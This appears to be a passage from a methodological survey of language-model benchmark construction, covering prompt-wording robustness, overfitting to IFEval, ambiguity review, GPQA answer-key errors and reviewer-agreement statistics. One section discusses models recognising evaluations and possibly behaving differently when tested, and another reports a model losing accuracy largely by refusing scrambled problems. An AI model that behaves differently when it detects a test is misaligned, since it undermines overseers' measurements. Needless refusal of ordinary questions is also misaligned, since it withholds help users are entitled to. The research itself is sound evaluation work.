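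Those templates changed only the instructions around a question. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded the questions themselves but kept the numbers and answers. They tested 34 models on 130 problems of high-school competition level, each reworded four ways. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 96.1% to 96.4%, while the largest drop among the small models was 11.5 points.

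Some of these losses may occur because the rewording changed a problem's meaning. In the paper's main example, the original says that a ratio "would be the same" if one thing happened or if another did, which means the two outcomes match. The new version says that the ratio "would remain the same", which could mean that it does not change from its present value. On that reading, the only solution is zero, which the question excludes. Kirtane and colleagues checked the new versions by hand, but such a check can miss a change in the correct answer when the paraphrase looks right.

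More recent work suggests that ordinary paraphrases matter less than odd formatting. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured how stable model rankings are when prompts change. For prompts without worked examples, the rank correlation was 0.80–0.89 for four kinds of paraphrase, but 0.63 for changes to line breaks. With worked examples, the correlations for paraphrases rose to 0.91–0.93. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 alterations to competition mathematics problems. All the models performed fairly well when words were replaced, but open models lost a lot of accuracy when the text was scrambled or visually encoded. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Few users write in these ways, so such drops are weak evidence of how a score on templated items would carry over to normal requests.

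### New kinds of instruction: IFBench

A model can follow the types of instruction it has practised, with any filler or paraphrase, and still fail at other types. This matters for IFEval because developers can train a model on exactly the 25 types it tests. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench to test for this failure. It has 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, attached to 300 real, previously unreleased user requests. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

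Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval in 2025, including some with only 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning the models had learned IFEval's constraints and not the general skill of following instructions. But they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

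Their training experiments distinguish between these explanations better. They trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, by rewarding it for satisfying constraints of 29 types that appear in neither benchmark. They then added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types to the training. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores changed much less. Training on IFEval's types therefore raises a model's IFEval score without improving the broader skill as much.

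Training on many types improved performance on new ones, but unevenly. The table compares the starting model with two models that had the full training, one of them built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 before training | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Tülu 3 after training | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 87.8% | 53.7% |

The trained Tülu model leads the trained Qwen model by 4.4 points on IFEval but trails it by 9.1 on IFBench, so which one looks better at following instructions depends on the benchmark.

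The experiments also varied the numbers filled into the training prompts. When these fell outside the test's range, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test had 1 to 20, IFEval scores were consistently lower than when the ranges matched. A wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as a matching range, and often better. So a model that has learned a type of constraint does not automatically apply it to every value.

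IFBench's constraints apply to the whole response, but a user might want a rule to apply only to the second paragraph. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on parts of a response, along with requirements about content. A good IFBench score is evidence about how well a model follows 58 more types of instruction, but IFBench does not test other types.

### Whether formulaic wording reveals a test

Wording could also affect scores by making a test recognisable. A model that detects an evaluation may behave more carefully than it would with a real user, and a stiff, formulaic request might help it detect one. A model normally receives one item at a time, so it can't see that hundreds of others share the same pattern. It would have to recognise the test from the style of that single item or from a memory of the benchmark from training.

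*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes work by Devbunova on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained to tell benchmark prompts from ordinary chats mainly tracked the prompts' format. When Devbunova paired the training prompts so that format no longer distinguished the two kinds, a signal of the evaluation context remained. Models therefore appear to represent whether they are being tested, but a measurement that doesn't control for format overstates how well they do so.

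Template wording could plausibly affect scores by helping models recognize that they are being tested, but no study appears to have measured this. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a study of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, recommends that benchmark builders write each item in two versions that differ only in how test-like they sound, then report the difference in scores. Builders could use the same method to measure the effect of template wording.

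### Reporting several templates

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats instead of a single score. To limit computation, their method tests each format on small batches of items, then concentrates on the formats that look best or worst. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version of such a range by reporting each method's worst, average and best scores across prompts.

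Suppose a builder writes four templates for moving a meeting and fills each with the same 100 combinations of people, dates and times, so that differences in scores between templates do not come from easier or harder dates. Two imaginary models might score as follows.

| Template | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Move my meeting with [person] to [date] at [time] | 92% | 88% |
| Can you reschedule [person] for [date], [time]? | 86% | 87% |
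| [person] can't make it, so put us down for [date] at [time] | 78% | 86% |
| [date] at [time] would suit [person] and me better | 76% | 87% |
| Average | 83% | 87% |
| Spread | 16 points | 2 points |

With only the first template, the builder would report that A is 4 points better than B. Averaged over all four templates, B is 4 points better, and it is much less sensitive to wording. The builder should report the number of templates beside the spread, because adding templates can widen the spread but never narrow it.

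Four templates are still too few to show that B is better on other wordings. The differences (A minus B) are 4, −1, −8 and −11 points, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of about 6.8. The standard error is therefore 3.4 (6.8 divided by the square root of 4). With so few templates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to 7, which includes zero. If further templates varied as much, the builder would need about 14 in total to distinguish a 4-point lead from chance.

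A stricter standard requires one model's worst score to beat the other's best. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) applied it to models trained on prompts from a single template, to check that they had not just learned its wording. The researchers tested four versions of the prompt, including one with an unrelated remark about the weather. All 12 models did better on their worst version after training than on their best version before it. Model B does not meet this standard, because its worst score is 86% and A's best is 92%.

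## Ambiguity and how a second reviewer looks for it

Testing several templates shows how much a score depends on wording, but it does not help when a request could mean two different things. Builders usually rely on a second reviewer to catch such requests before release. How many the reviewer catches depends on what they look for and what they have seen before starting.

### What counts as ambiguous

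An item is ambiguous only if its instruction has two reasonable readings with different correct answers. For example, "Cancel my meetings on Monday and Tuesday afternoon" could cover all of Monday or only Monday afternoon. If the calendar is empty on Monday morning, both readings lead to the same final calendar and the item is harmless. If there is a meeting at 10 am that day, the item is ambiguous. A reviewer therefore has to check the instruction against the materials. When a script combines one template with hundreds of calendars, the same sentence can be harmless in some items and ambiguous in others.

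Other problems look similar but need different repairs. The table applies the definition to five requests to a calendar assistant.

| Request | Problem | What would settle the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my meetings on Monday and Tuesday afternoon", with a meeting on Monday at 10 am | Ambiguity | Knowing which of two things the user meant |
| "Book an hour early in the afternoon", when the only free hour starts at 2:30 pm | Vagueness | A cut-off, which the user may never have had in mind |
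| "Invite Dana's manager", when no file names the manager | Missing information | One more fact |
| "Find the first hour when all nine people are free", across five time zones | Difficulty | Careful work with the calendars |
| "Decline whichever of these two meetings matters less" | Legitimate disagreement | Possibly nothing, since informed people may weigh the meetings differently |

A reviewer can write out the readings of an ambiguous request as separate sentences, but a vague phrase has only one meaning, without a sharp boundary. For example, "early in the afternoon" fits 1 pm well, 2:30 pm more or less and 4 pm badly. The builder can keep the phrase if every free hour in the calendar clearly fits or clearly doesn't.

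When information is missing, the reader understands the request but cannot carry it out. Builders sometimes leave information out on purpose. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of accounting work whose initial pool included 24 tasks that a model should refuse or ask about. The builders removed these tasks before release, partly because there were so few. Such a task can still have a clear correct answer, which is to ask for clarification.

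Missing information can also cause ambiguity. A request for "sales by region" that gives no year could mean this year's sales or all sales on record. A reviewer needs to notice the gap but does not have to decide which label fits. For *DataSpace*, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers a list of places to look for such gaps, including what each row should represent, which records to include, the units, the period, the order of rows, and what to do with blanks and duplicates. The reviewers also considered whether the request led to one complete table "without relying on hidden assumptions".

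### When informed people differ

Rewording cannot always fix the last kind of problem in the table. In a 2022 paper, Barbara Plank called it human label variation and argued against treating it simply as noise. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had published evidence for this in 2019, after asking people to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreements often persisted when they collected more judgments and changed how much context people saw. If careless mistakes had caused the disagreements, more judgments should have made one answer stand out. Scoring against only the majority answer would mark a defensible minority answer wrong.

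Ambiguity can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary defect. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose 319 medical exam questions so that GPT-4 would get most of them wrong, then had two clinicians answer each one without seeing the answer key. On 97 questions, neither clinician gave the key's answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were hard, the keys were wrong, or the clinicians were following British standards on an American exam. In the last case, the builder could fix the question by naming the country whose guidelines apply.

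Another dataset from Recchia and colleagues has a disagreement that more information would not settle. It includes 48 questions that ask which of two sentences in Lojban, a constructed language, is grammatical. One expert objected to 18 of them because both sentences broke certain rules. A second expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking those rules makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answer was still clearly the better of the two. Recchia and colleagues kept the 18 questions but marked them so that other researchers can leave them out. This seems better than deleting them, because a benchmark without disputed questions could not be used to test how models handle disputes.

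### How seeing the key affects a review

A reviewer can read an item together with its answer key, or answer the item before seeing the key (blind re-solving). Either way, the reviewer can also use a checklist.

Seeing the key first makes alternative readings harder to notice, because the reviewer then checks only whether the key is correct, and an ambiguous item has another correct answer too. Suppose the key for the Monday request keeps the 10 am meeting. A reviewer who sees this can confirm that it fits the instruction and has no reason to look further. If a blind reviewer cancels the 10 am meeting instead, their calendar will differ from the key, and the ambiguity can be found by comparing the two.

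Blind re-solving exposes an ambiguity only if a reviewer happens to take the other reading. If 30% of readers would cancel the morning meeting, one blind reviewer has a 30% chance of exposing it. Two independent reviewers have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²), and four have a 76% chance.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing the answer key affects review, using language models as reviewers. Its system writes finance and law tasks from public documents. One model works out a reference answer, and a second derives its own answer from the same evidence without seeing the first. Comparing the two answers exposed 133 defects. Chen and colleagues then gave the unrepaired tasks to inspectors that could see the reference answer and had to find what was wrong with it. Even with a second inspector checking after the first, the inspectors correctly identified 76 of the defects (57%), partly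 identified 15 and missed 42.

The inspectors found most numerical errors and most cases of missing evidence. They did worse when the reference answer was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. This would be expected if seeing the reference answer makes alternative readings harder to notice. But blind re-solving had already caught all 133 defects, so the experiment cannot show what inspectors find that blind re-solving misses. The result may also not apply to human reviewers.

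Weaker evidence suggests that any proposed answer can influence a human expert. In Recchia and colleagues' study, clinicians saw an answer written by GPT-4 but not the answer key. On the first 149 questions, the clinician who answered every question agreed with GPT-4 69.1% of the time. For the remaining 170, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on this set. That clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The pool of clinicians who gave the second answers showed almost no change. The two batches contained different questions, so the warning may not have caused the shift.

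A blind reviewer cannot see whether the grader requires something that isn't in the instruction. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of review on their finance tasks. A reviewer who saw only what the solver would see sent back 21.2% of the tasks that eventually reached the benchmark. A later reviewer, who also saw the reference answer and the scoring rules, sent back 44.5%. The most common reason for repairs was a mismatch between the question and the scoring rules. Builders therefore need both reviews, with the blind one first, because a reviewer who has seen the answer key can no longer review the task blind.

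### GPQA

GPQA is a well-known benchmark that relied on blind experts. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, it has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The questions are meant to be "Google-proof", so that capable people from other fields cannot answer them by searching the web. David Rein and colleagues built it in five stages:

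1. An expert writes a question, its options and an explanation of the answer.
2. A second expert in the field answers it without seeing the key, then reads the explanation and suggests changes.
3. The writer revises the question.
4. A third expert answers the revised version.
5. Three people with expertise in other fields try to answer it using the web.

The second, third and fourth stages are meant to make the question clear and its answer key correct. The fifth measures difficulty. The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. The experts got 65% right. LabIndex, a website that summarises benchmarks, gives their score as 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. An expert may answer wrongly because the question is hard, because they have a gap in their knowledge, or because the question or its key is defective.

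The Diamond subset is meant to keep the best questions. *Sanity Checks* defines it as the questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. This leaves 198 questions. The first condition should remove most questions that are unclear or have a wrong answer key, but the second makes any remaining wrong keys more likely to stay in, because non-experts who find the true answer are marked as incorrect.

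The multiple-choice format also gives blind reviewers a hint. An expert whose interpretation leads to a number not among the options will probably reread the question and find the interpretation the writer intended. A model gets the same hint, so this does little harm to the multiple-choice score. It becomes a problem if someone reuses the questions without the options.

The stated rule also seems incomplete. LabIndex lists the experts' accuracy on the Diamond questions as 81.3%, but it would be 100% if both experts had answered every question correctly. The builders probably also accepted some questions when an expert answered wrongly but recognised the mistake after reading the explanation. This is reasonable for careless errors, but those experts agreed with the key only after seeing it, when alternative readings are harder to notice.

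Recchia and colleagues later asked 20 experts, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, to review the Diamond questions along with step-by-step solutions based on the writers' explanations. Recchia and colleagues marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the question writers. One of the original validators had also expressed doubt about several of these questions, but they were kept. The new experts could see the intended answers, so they may have missed some ambiguous questions.

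LabIndex reports a higher estimate from the research group Epoch AI, that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because models now do so well. The best score there is 95.45%, or about 189 questions out of 198. If 16 questions are invalid, a model with that score must have matched the key on at least seven of them. It could do this by luck, by reading an unclear question the way its writer did, or by remembering the key from its training data. A score of 95% is therefore not evidence that 95% of the keys are right. The top three models are within 0.75 points, or less than two questions, so the doubtful keys could easily determine their order.

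### Four recent reviews

DataSpace has one of the strictest review procedures. Its 410 tasks ask an AI agent to produce a table from a folder of databases, documents and videos. Two reviewers from a panel of 11 experts solve each task, and the software locks their answers before showing them the answer key. They must also cite their evidence and record how they interpreted the request. This record can reveal that they interpreted the request differently even when their tables match.

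After seeing the answer key, each reviewer decides whether it is right and writes rules for comparing answers, such as how many decimal places count. The task passes only if both accept the key and their rules are identical. Otherwise they discuss the evidence, someone repairs the task, and the same two people check it again. If they cannot agree, the task is dropped.

An ambiguous task can still pass in two ways. First, passing depends on the verdicts reviewers give after seeing the key, so a reviewer who first answered differently can change their mind. Second, the same pair of reviewers checks a repaired task, and they already know the intended answer. A new reviewer could better judge whether the new wording is clear.

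As a final check, APEX-Accounting had accountants who had not seen the tasks before solve a sample of 20, using only the instructions and files. Their answers differed from the reference answer on one task, on 3 of its 19 scoring criteria. The 20 tasks had 276 criteria in total.

Benchek and colleagues concluded that the other 19 tasks each had a single defensible answer, but one reviewer's matching answer per task is not enough to show this. If 30% of accountants would read a task differently, a single reviewer would still agree with the key 70% of the time. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks on which a new accountant would disagree with the key runs from almost 0 to about 25%.

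Reviewers of *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 240 office-work tasks, saw the reference answer and the scoring criteria from the start. Two people independently reviewed each of 96 sampled tasks, and they passed 84, flagged 10 and rejected 2. Seven of the 12 problem tasks had ambiguous wording, and the reference answers for the other five missed a stated requirement. So reviewers who see the reference answer can still find ambiguity, though nobody knows how much more a blind review would have found. If the 144 tasks outside the sample had problems at the same rate, about 18 would need repair.

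Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) used a checklist in *No More, No Less*. They took 89 tasks for AI agents that work in a command-line terminal and removed a necessary detail from each instruction. They put the detail back as a hint in a file or a command's output, next to an irrelevant request that the agent should ignore. Four reviewers answered five questions about each task, such as whether the shortened instruction kept the original goal. A task failed a reviewer's check if that reviewer answered "no" or "unsure" to any question.

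Sixty of the 89 tasks needed revision. For 25 of these, only one of the four reviewers objected, so a single reviewer would probably have passed many of them. The reviewers objected most often to the hints, which frequently did not match the missing detail.

A checklist directs reviewers to the problems its author expected. None of the five questions covered whether an agent could solve the task without the hint. Mavali and colleagues checked this by running Claude Opus 4.7 on the shortened instructions, and excluded six tasks it could still solve. For ambiguity, a useful checklist question would be "What else could this mean, and would the answer change?", because a reviewer can't answer it by confirming the answer key.

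These reviews found problems in 5% of the APEX-Accounting tasks, 12.5% of the *EVOCOWORK* tasks and 67% of the terminal tasks. These rates can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality, because the accounting tasks had already been through an expert review and automated checks, while the terminal tasks were new rewrites and failed if any of four people was unsure.

### Whether a model can be the second reviewer

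Models are much cheaper than experts and can review every item. Chen and colleagues compared models with experts on 50 of their finance tasks. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra the same material as the experts, including the reference answer and scoring rules. The experts had found problems in five tasks, and both models flagged all five. Fable also flagged nine tasks that the experts' review had not confirmed as faulty, and Astra flagged seven.

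In most of these false alarms, the model flagged a normal requirement about format or precision, or flagged the scoring rules as likely to unfairly reject an equivalent wording. In others, it missed a limit already stated in the question. Chen and colleagues recommend using models as a first screen and having an expert check what they flag. An expert would have had to read at most 14 of these 50 tasks.

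Five problems are too few to show that models rarely miss one. Even if a model finds all five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of problems it finds extends down to about 48%. The experts are also an imperfect standard, since a model that flags a real problem they missed would be marked as raising a false alarm. Across the full set of 186 finance tasks they reviewed, one expert flagged 14 and the other flagged five. A later check confirmed 12 problems, so the second expert must have missed at least seven.

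The results in other fields are harder to interpret. In medicine, each model flagged three tasks out of 50, and human reviewers confirmed none. In energy, Fable flagged two and Astra four, and human reviewers confirmed two. The human reviewers were computer scientists working with help from a language model, so they may have missed problems that a specialist would recognise.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested a model as an ambiguity filter. They studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" and looked for models that tended to give the same answer to both. Matching answers contradict each other only if the questions are clear, so the study depended on removing ambiguous pairs.

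Their filter, based on GPT-4o, first evaluates each question separately, using the question, the names of the two things and the facts retrieved about them. It then checks whether answering yes to both questions, or no to both, would be a contradiction. To validate the filter, one of the researchers labelled 800 questions (400 pairs) as clear or ambiguous without knowing the filter's results, choosing "ambiguous" when in doubt.

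Half of these questions came from the finished dataset. The other 400 were new, and the filter's precision and recall come from these.

| | Researcher: ambiguous | Researcher: clear |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: ambiguous | 45 | 73 |
| Filter: clear | 11 | 271 |

The filter flagged 118 questions, including 45 of the 56 that were ambiguous, which gives it a recall of 80.4% and a precision of 38.1%. Arcuschin and colleagues accept the low precision because discarding a clear question only reduces the dataset's coverage, whereas keeping an ambiguous one could distort their results. The filter would waste too much work if experts had spent hours writing each question.

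For users of a dataset, the share of kept items that are ambiguous matters more than recall. The researcher judged 2.0% of 300 pairs kept by the filter to be ambiguous (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.3%). This is lower than a recall of 80% might suggest because the filter discards a pair if it flags either question. Only two of the 100 new pairs it kept were ambiguous, so at least seven of the 11 ambiguous questions it missed were in pairs it discarded anyway.

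Whether 2% is low enough depends on what the benchmark measures. It would hardly matter when comparing two models that score 20 points apart. But in this study, nine of the 16 models gave contradictory answers on fewer than 2% of pairs, with a lowest rate of 0.04%, so the remaining ambiguous pairs could in principle account for all of their contradictions. Arcuschin and colleagues ran further checks on location comparisons, such as asking which of two places is further north only when both are at nearly the same longitude. Some models still contradicted themselves, but two of the six tested no longer did.

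The researcher who labelled the questions could see the retrieved facts, which may have made other readings harder to notice. One pair of questions in the dataset asks whether Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, and whether Pavlohrad has a smaller area than Mérida. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to the first question in 8 of 10 attempts and to the second in 9 of 10. When answering the first, it usually gave the area of Mérida's city proper or urban area, typically under 40 square kilometres. Arcuschin and colleagues plausibly interpret this as the model choosing facts to suit its answer. But "Mérida" can also mean a larger administrative area, and if that area is larger than Pavlohrad, the question is also ambiguous. A reviewer who sees only one figure for each city has no reason to ask which boundary each figure is based on.

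## How reviewer agreement is measured and what it misses

Benchmark papers usually report the result of a second-reviewer check as a single agreement figure. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers reach the same verdict. It can be high even when the reviews are worthless. If two people each reject a random 5% of items without reading them, they will still agree on about 90%.

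### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share expected if each reviewer had accepted and rejected the same number of items but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

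Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, built a benchmark of requests to business software. One author and Anthropic's model Claude each decided which of 251 candidate queries to keep.

| | Claude: keep | Claude: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Author: keep | 249 | 1 |
| Author: reject | 0 | 1 |

The two reviewers agreed on 250 of 251 queries, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 250/251, or 0.99602. By chance, both would keep a query with probability (250/251) × (249/251) and both would reject it with probability (1/251) × (2/251). The sum of these is the expected agreement, p_e, which is 0.98811. Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), or 0.00791/0.01189, which is 0.665.

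Kappa is much lower than the 99.6% agreement rate because the reviewers rejected so few queries. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. One reviewer rejected one query and the other rejected two, so chance would produce only about three disagreements, and the single actual disagreement lowers kappa by about a third. If each reviewer had rejected half of the queries, chance would have produced about 125 disagreements, and one actual disagreement would have lowered kappa by only 0.008.

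Kappa is also very unstable with so few rejections. If Claude had rejected only the query that the author rejected, kappa would be 1. If it had rejected two other queries instead, agreement would still be 98.8%, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

A similar kappa can be based on much more evidence. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, had two people review 365 tasks that test how AI agents respond to false accusations about their finished work. The reviewers agreed on whether to release 340 of the tasks (93.2%), with a kappa of 0.64. These figures imply that they agreed on rejecting about 26 tasks and that chance would have produced about 69 disagreements instead of 25. On a common scale, any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so agreement on these tasks and on Khan and Farea's queries would fall in the same category.

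### Other coefficients

Papers also report coefficients that estimate chance agreement in other ways:

- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, with all the reviewers' verdicts pooled. It can handle more than two reviewers and missing verdicts. For Khan and Farea's queries it is also 0.665.
- The Brennan–Prediger coefficient treats every verdict as equally likely, so p_e is 0.5 when there are two options. For the same queries it is 0.992. Bean and colleagues reported it with percent agreement in their review of 445 benchmarks because many of their answers were heavily unbalanced.
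- Gwet's AC1 sets p_e to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of acceptances. This approaches zero when reviewers accept nearly everything. Here AC1 is 0.996.

The choice of agreement measure matters most when reviewers accept nearly everything, as they usually do. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) is a Ukrainian and English benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and displaced people. Pairs of annotators answered 240 multiple-choice questions and judged whether each one needed revision. They agreed on 92.9% of the answers and 92.5% of the revision judgments, but alpha was 0.89 for the answers and 0.07 for the revision judgments. On the benchmark's sets of three sentences, first-round reviewers agreed 83% of the time, with an alpha of 0.03 and an AC1 of 0.80.

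Makovska and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the large share of acceptances, an effect known as the prevalence paradox. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gives the same explanation for kappas of exactly zero. Kappa must be zero if one annotator gives every item the same verdict, because observed agreement (p_o) then equals the agreement expected by chance (p_e).

This explanation is only partly right. A high share of acceptances makes kappa and alpha unstable, but a value near zero still means the reviewers rarely flagged the same items. In the first round of *WarBias*, about 246 reviews flagged a problem in 223 different sets of sentences. Either many of the flags were false alarms, or each reviewer found a different small part of the real defects. AC1 does not distinguish between these possibilities.

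AC1 can also stay high when reviewers share no flags. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of seizure detection in newborns, found that AC1 stayed above 90% in simulations even when every case of the rarer class was missed. In a validation check reported in *Pander Score* (2026), a language model flagged one of 77 prompts as containing new evidence, and human raters flagged five others. The model and the raters agreed on 92% of prompts, and AC1 would be 0.92, but kappa would be −0.02. The paper calls this validation uninformative.

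In *BenchBench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two people check model-written exam questions for fatal flaws. The table compares their result with the others. Some of the table's figures are calculated from published percentages and coefficients.

| Review | Items | Agreement | Kappa or alpha | Both flagged | Only one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Farea | 251 | 99.6% | 0.665 | 1 | 1 |
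| Zheng and colleagues | 146 | 97.3% | 0.32 | 1 | 4 |
| Mao and colleagues | 365 | 93.2% | 0.64 | about 26 | 25 |
| Makovska and colleagues, questions | 240 | 92.5% | 0.07 | about 1 | 18 |
| *Pander Score* | 77 | 92% | −0.02 | 0 | 6 |

The last two columns are the most useful for judging a review. In Mao and colleagues' study, about half of the tasks flagged by either reviewer were flagged by both, so the reviewers seem to have been looking for the same problems. Zheng and colleagues' reviewers agreed more often overall but shared only one flag out of five.

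### Defects that both reviewers miss

No agreement coefficient measures how many defects both reviewers miss. Suppose two people review 1,000 calendar items. One finds 30 defective items and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. They agree on 974 items (97.4%), including any defective items they both missed, and kappa is 0.47.

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many they missed. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe how to apply this to reviewers, with the first reviewer's finds as the marked animals. In the calendar example, the second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30 defects, or 40%. If that reviewer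 finds 40% of all defects, then the 20 they found are 40% of the total:

N = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

Together the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 defects, so an estimated 12 remain.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to find a defect that the first missed as one that the first found. Shared training can break this assumption, and the estimate then omits any kind of defect that neither reviewer can find. Suppose both reviewers learned to check the wording of requests but not the calendars behind them. If the wording contains 50 defects and the reviewers find 60% and 40% of them, the counts are the same as before, with 30 and 20 found and 12 in common, and the estimate is still 50. If the calendars contain another 30 defects, the true total is 80, and 42 remain undiscovered instead of 12.

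Even mild dependence between reviewers can cause a large error. In an example from *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), the second of three samples catches 60% of what the first caught and 50% of the rest. If these were three reviewers and there were 1,000 defects, together they would find 875. Assuming that the first two were independent would give an estimate of about 42 remaining defects, when the true number is 125.

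Reviewers' finds can also be dependent without any shared training, because some defects are easier for everyone to find. These defects increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. The estimate can be too high if one reviewer concentrates on wording and the other on answer keys, because they will find few of the same defects even if together they miss little. False alarms also raise the estimate, so someone has to confirm the flags before counting them. In *WarBias*, most requests to rewrite a question came from annotators who expected a definite answer when the correct one was "not enough information".

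Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the capture-recapture method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Benchmarks often have only two reviewers, so their builders should treat a capture-recapture estimate as a warning about missed defects, not a count of them.

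Another way to measure what reviewers miss is to plant defects. Makovska and colleagues did this in their second round, where reviewers caught the planted error in 80% of 109 reviews. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of defects will both miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. Software engineers have objected to this method because real defects may be harder to find than planted ones. In this study, reviewers also received immediate feedback on planted errors, which may have helped them recognise later ones.

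### From agreement to a sound item

To conclude from a high agreement figure that a particular item is sound, a reader needs several premises:

1. At least two reviewers checked the item.
2. They reached their verdicts independently.
3. They meant the same thing by the same verdict.
4. The figure describes their original verdicts on all the candidate items.
5. If the item had a defect, at least one of them would have noticed.

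Many benchmark builders have a second person check only a sample of the questions. For *CrossCheck-Bench*, a set of 14,690 questions about contradictions between images and text, Tian, Si and colleagues (2025) had three reviewers check 40% for ambiguity and shortcuts, and 12% of those needed revision. If the rest had problems at the same rate, about 1,060 more questions would need revision. Tian and colleagues measured agreement on a separate 10% and reported that it confirmed the annotations were stable, but they did not give a figure for it.

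A sample is more informative if the builder explains how it was chosen. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, a second person answered 180 items, 44.3% of the benchmark, and the rest had only one human annotator. The 180 included extra items of medium and high difficulty, so agreement on them may be lower than it would be on the rest.

Reviewers who start from the same suggestion may also not be independent. Khan and Farea's two annotators agreed on all 415 labels for the queries they both kept, a kappa of 1. But both had seen machine-suggested labels, so both could have accepted a plausible wrong one. Khan and Farea acknowledge that the figure measures agreement on corrections, not independent labelling.

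Using a benchmark's authors as reviewers causes a similar problem. One of the two annotators for *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark about memory in conversations, was its author. Authors know what they meant by an item, so they may miss another reading of it even if they can't see the answer key. Colleagues who helped design the benchmark may share the same assumptions. In Mao and colleagues' project, the model that wrote the tasks also repeated the human reviewers' checks in a new session, and it could easily interpret an unclear instruction the same way it had when writing it.

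Working conditions can also make reviewers miss the same defects. In the first round of *WarBias*, all 16 annotators went through the same rows in the same order, so any tiredness would have affected the same items. Makovska and colleagues varied the order in the second round.

Reviewers can also give the same verdict while holding different opinions. Khan and Farea's annotators often rewrote the queries they "kept". The author revised 156 of the 251 queries and Claude revised 149, so both could agree to keep a query when only one thought its original wording was acceptable. Zheng and colleagues' reviewers also rated each question's ambiguity from 1 to 5, and alpha for these ratings was −0.88, close to the lowest possible value for two reviewers. Zheng and colleagues attribute their low alphas to differences in how the reviewers used the scales and to ratings bunched at the top. A value this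 low could also mean that one reviewer used 5 for "very ambiguous" and the other used it for "very clear".

Measuring agreement after reviewers discuss their disputes overstates how often they agreed at first. If they settle every dispute, they will agree on 100% of items. Removing disputed items has a similar effect. *TWIST*'s annotators had a kappa of 0.565 on all 200 candidates and 0.851 on the 161 that remained, above the project's preset target of 0.8. The higher figure describes the released items, but the builders had selected those items partly because the annotators agreed on them. The lower figure is a better measure of how clear the original items were. The annotators agreed on only 36 of the 74 items meant to contain a contradiction, and both marked 31 items as not self-contained. Of those 31, 26 came from two extra batches generated to fill a quota.

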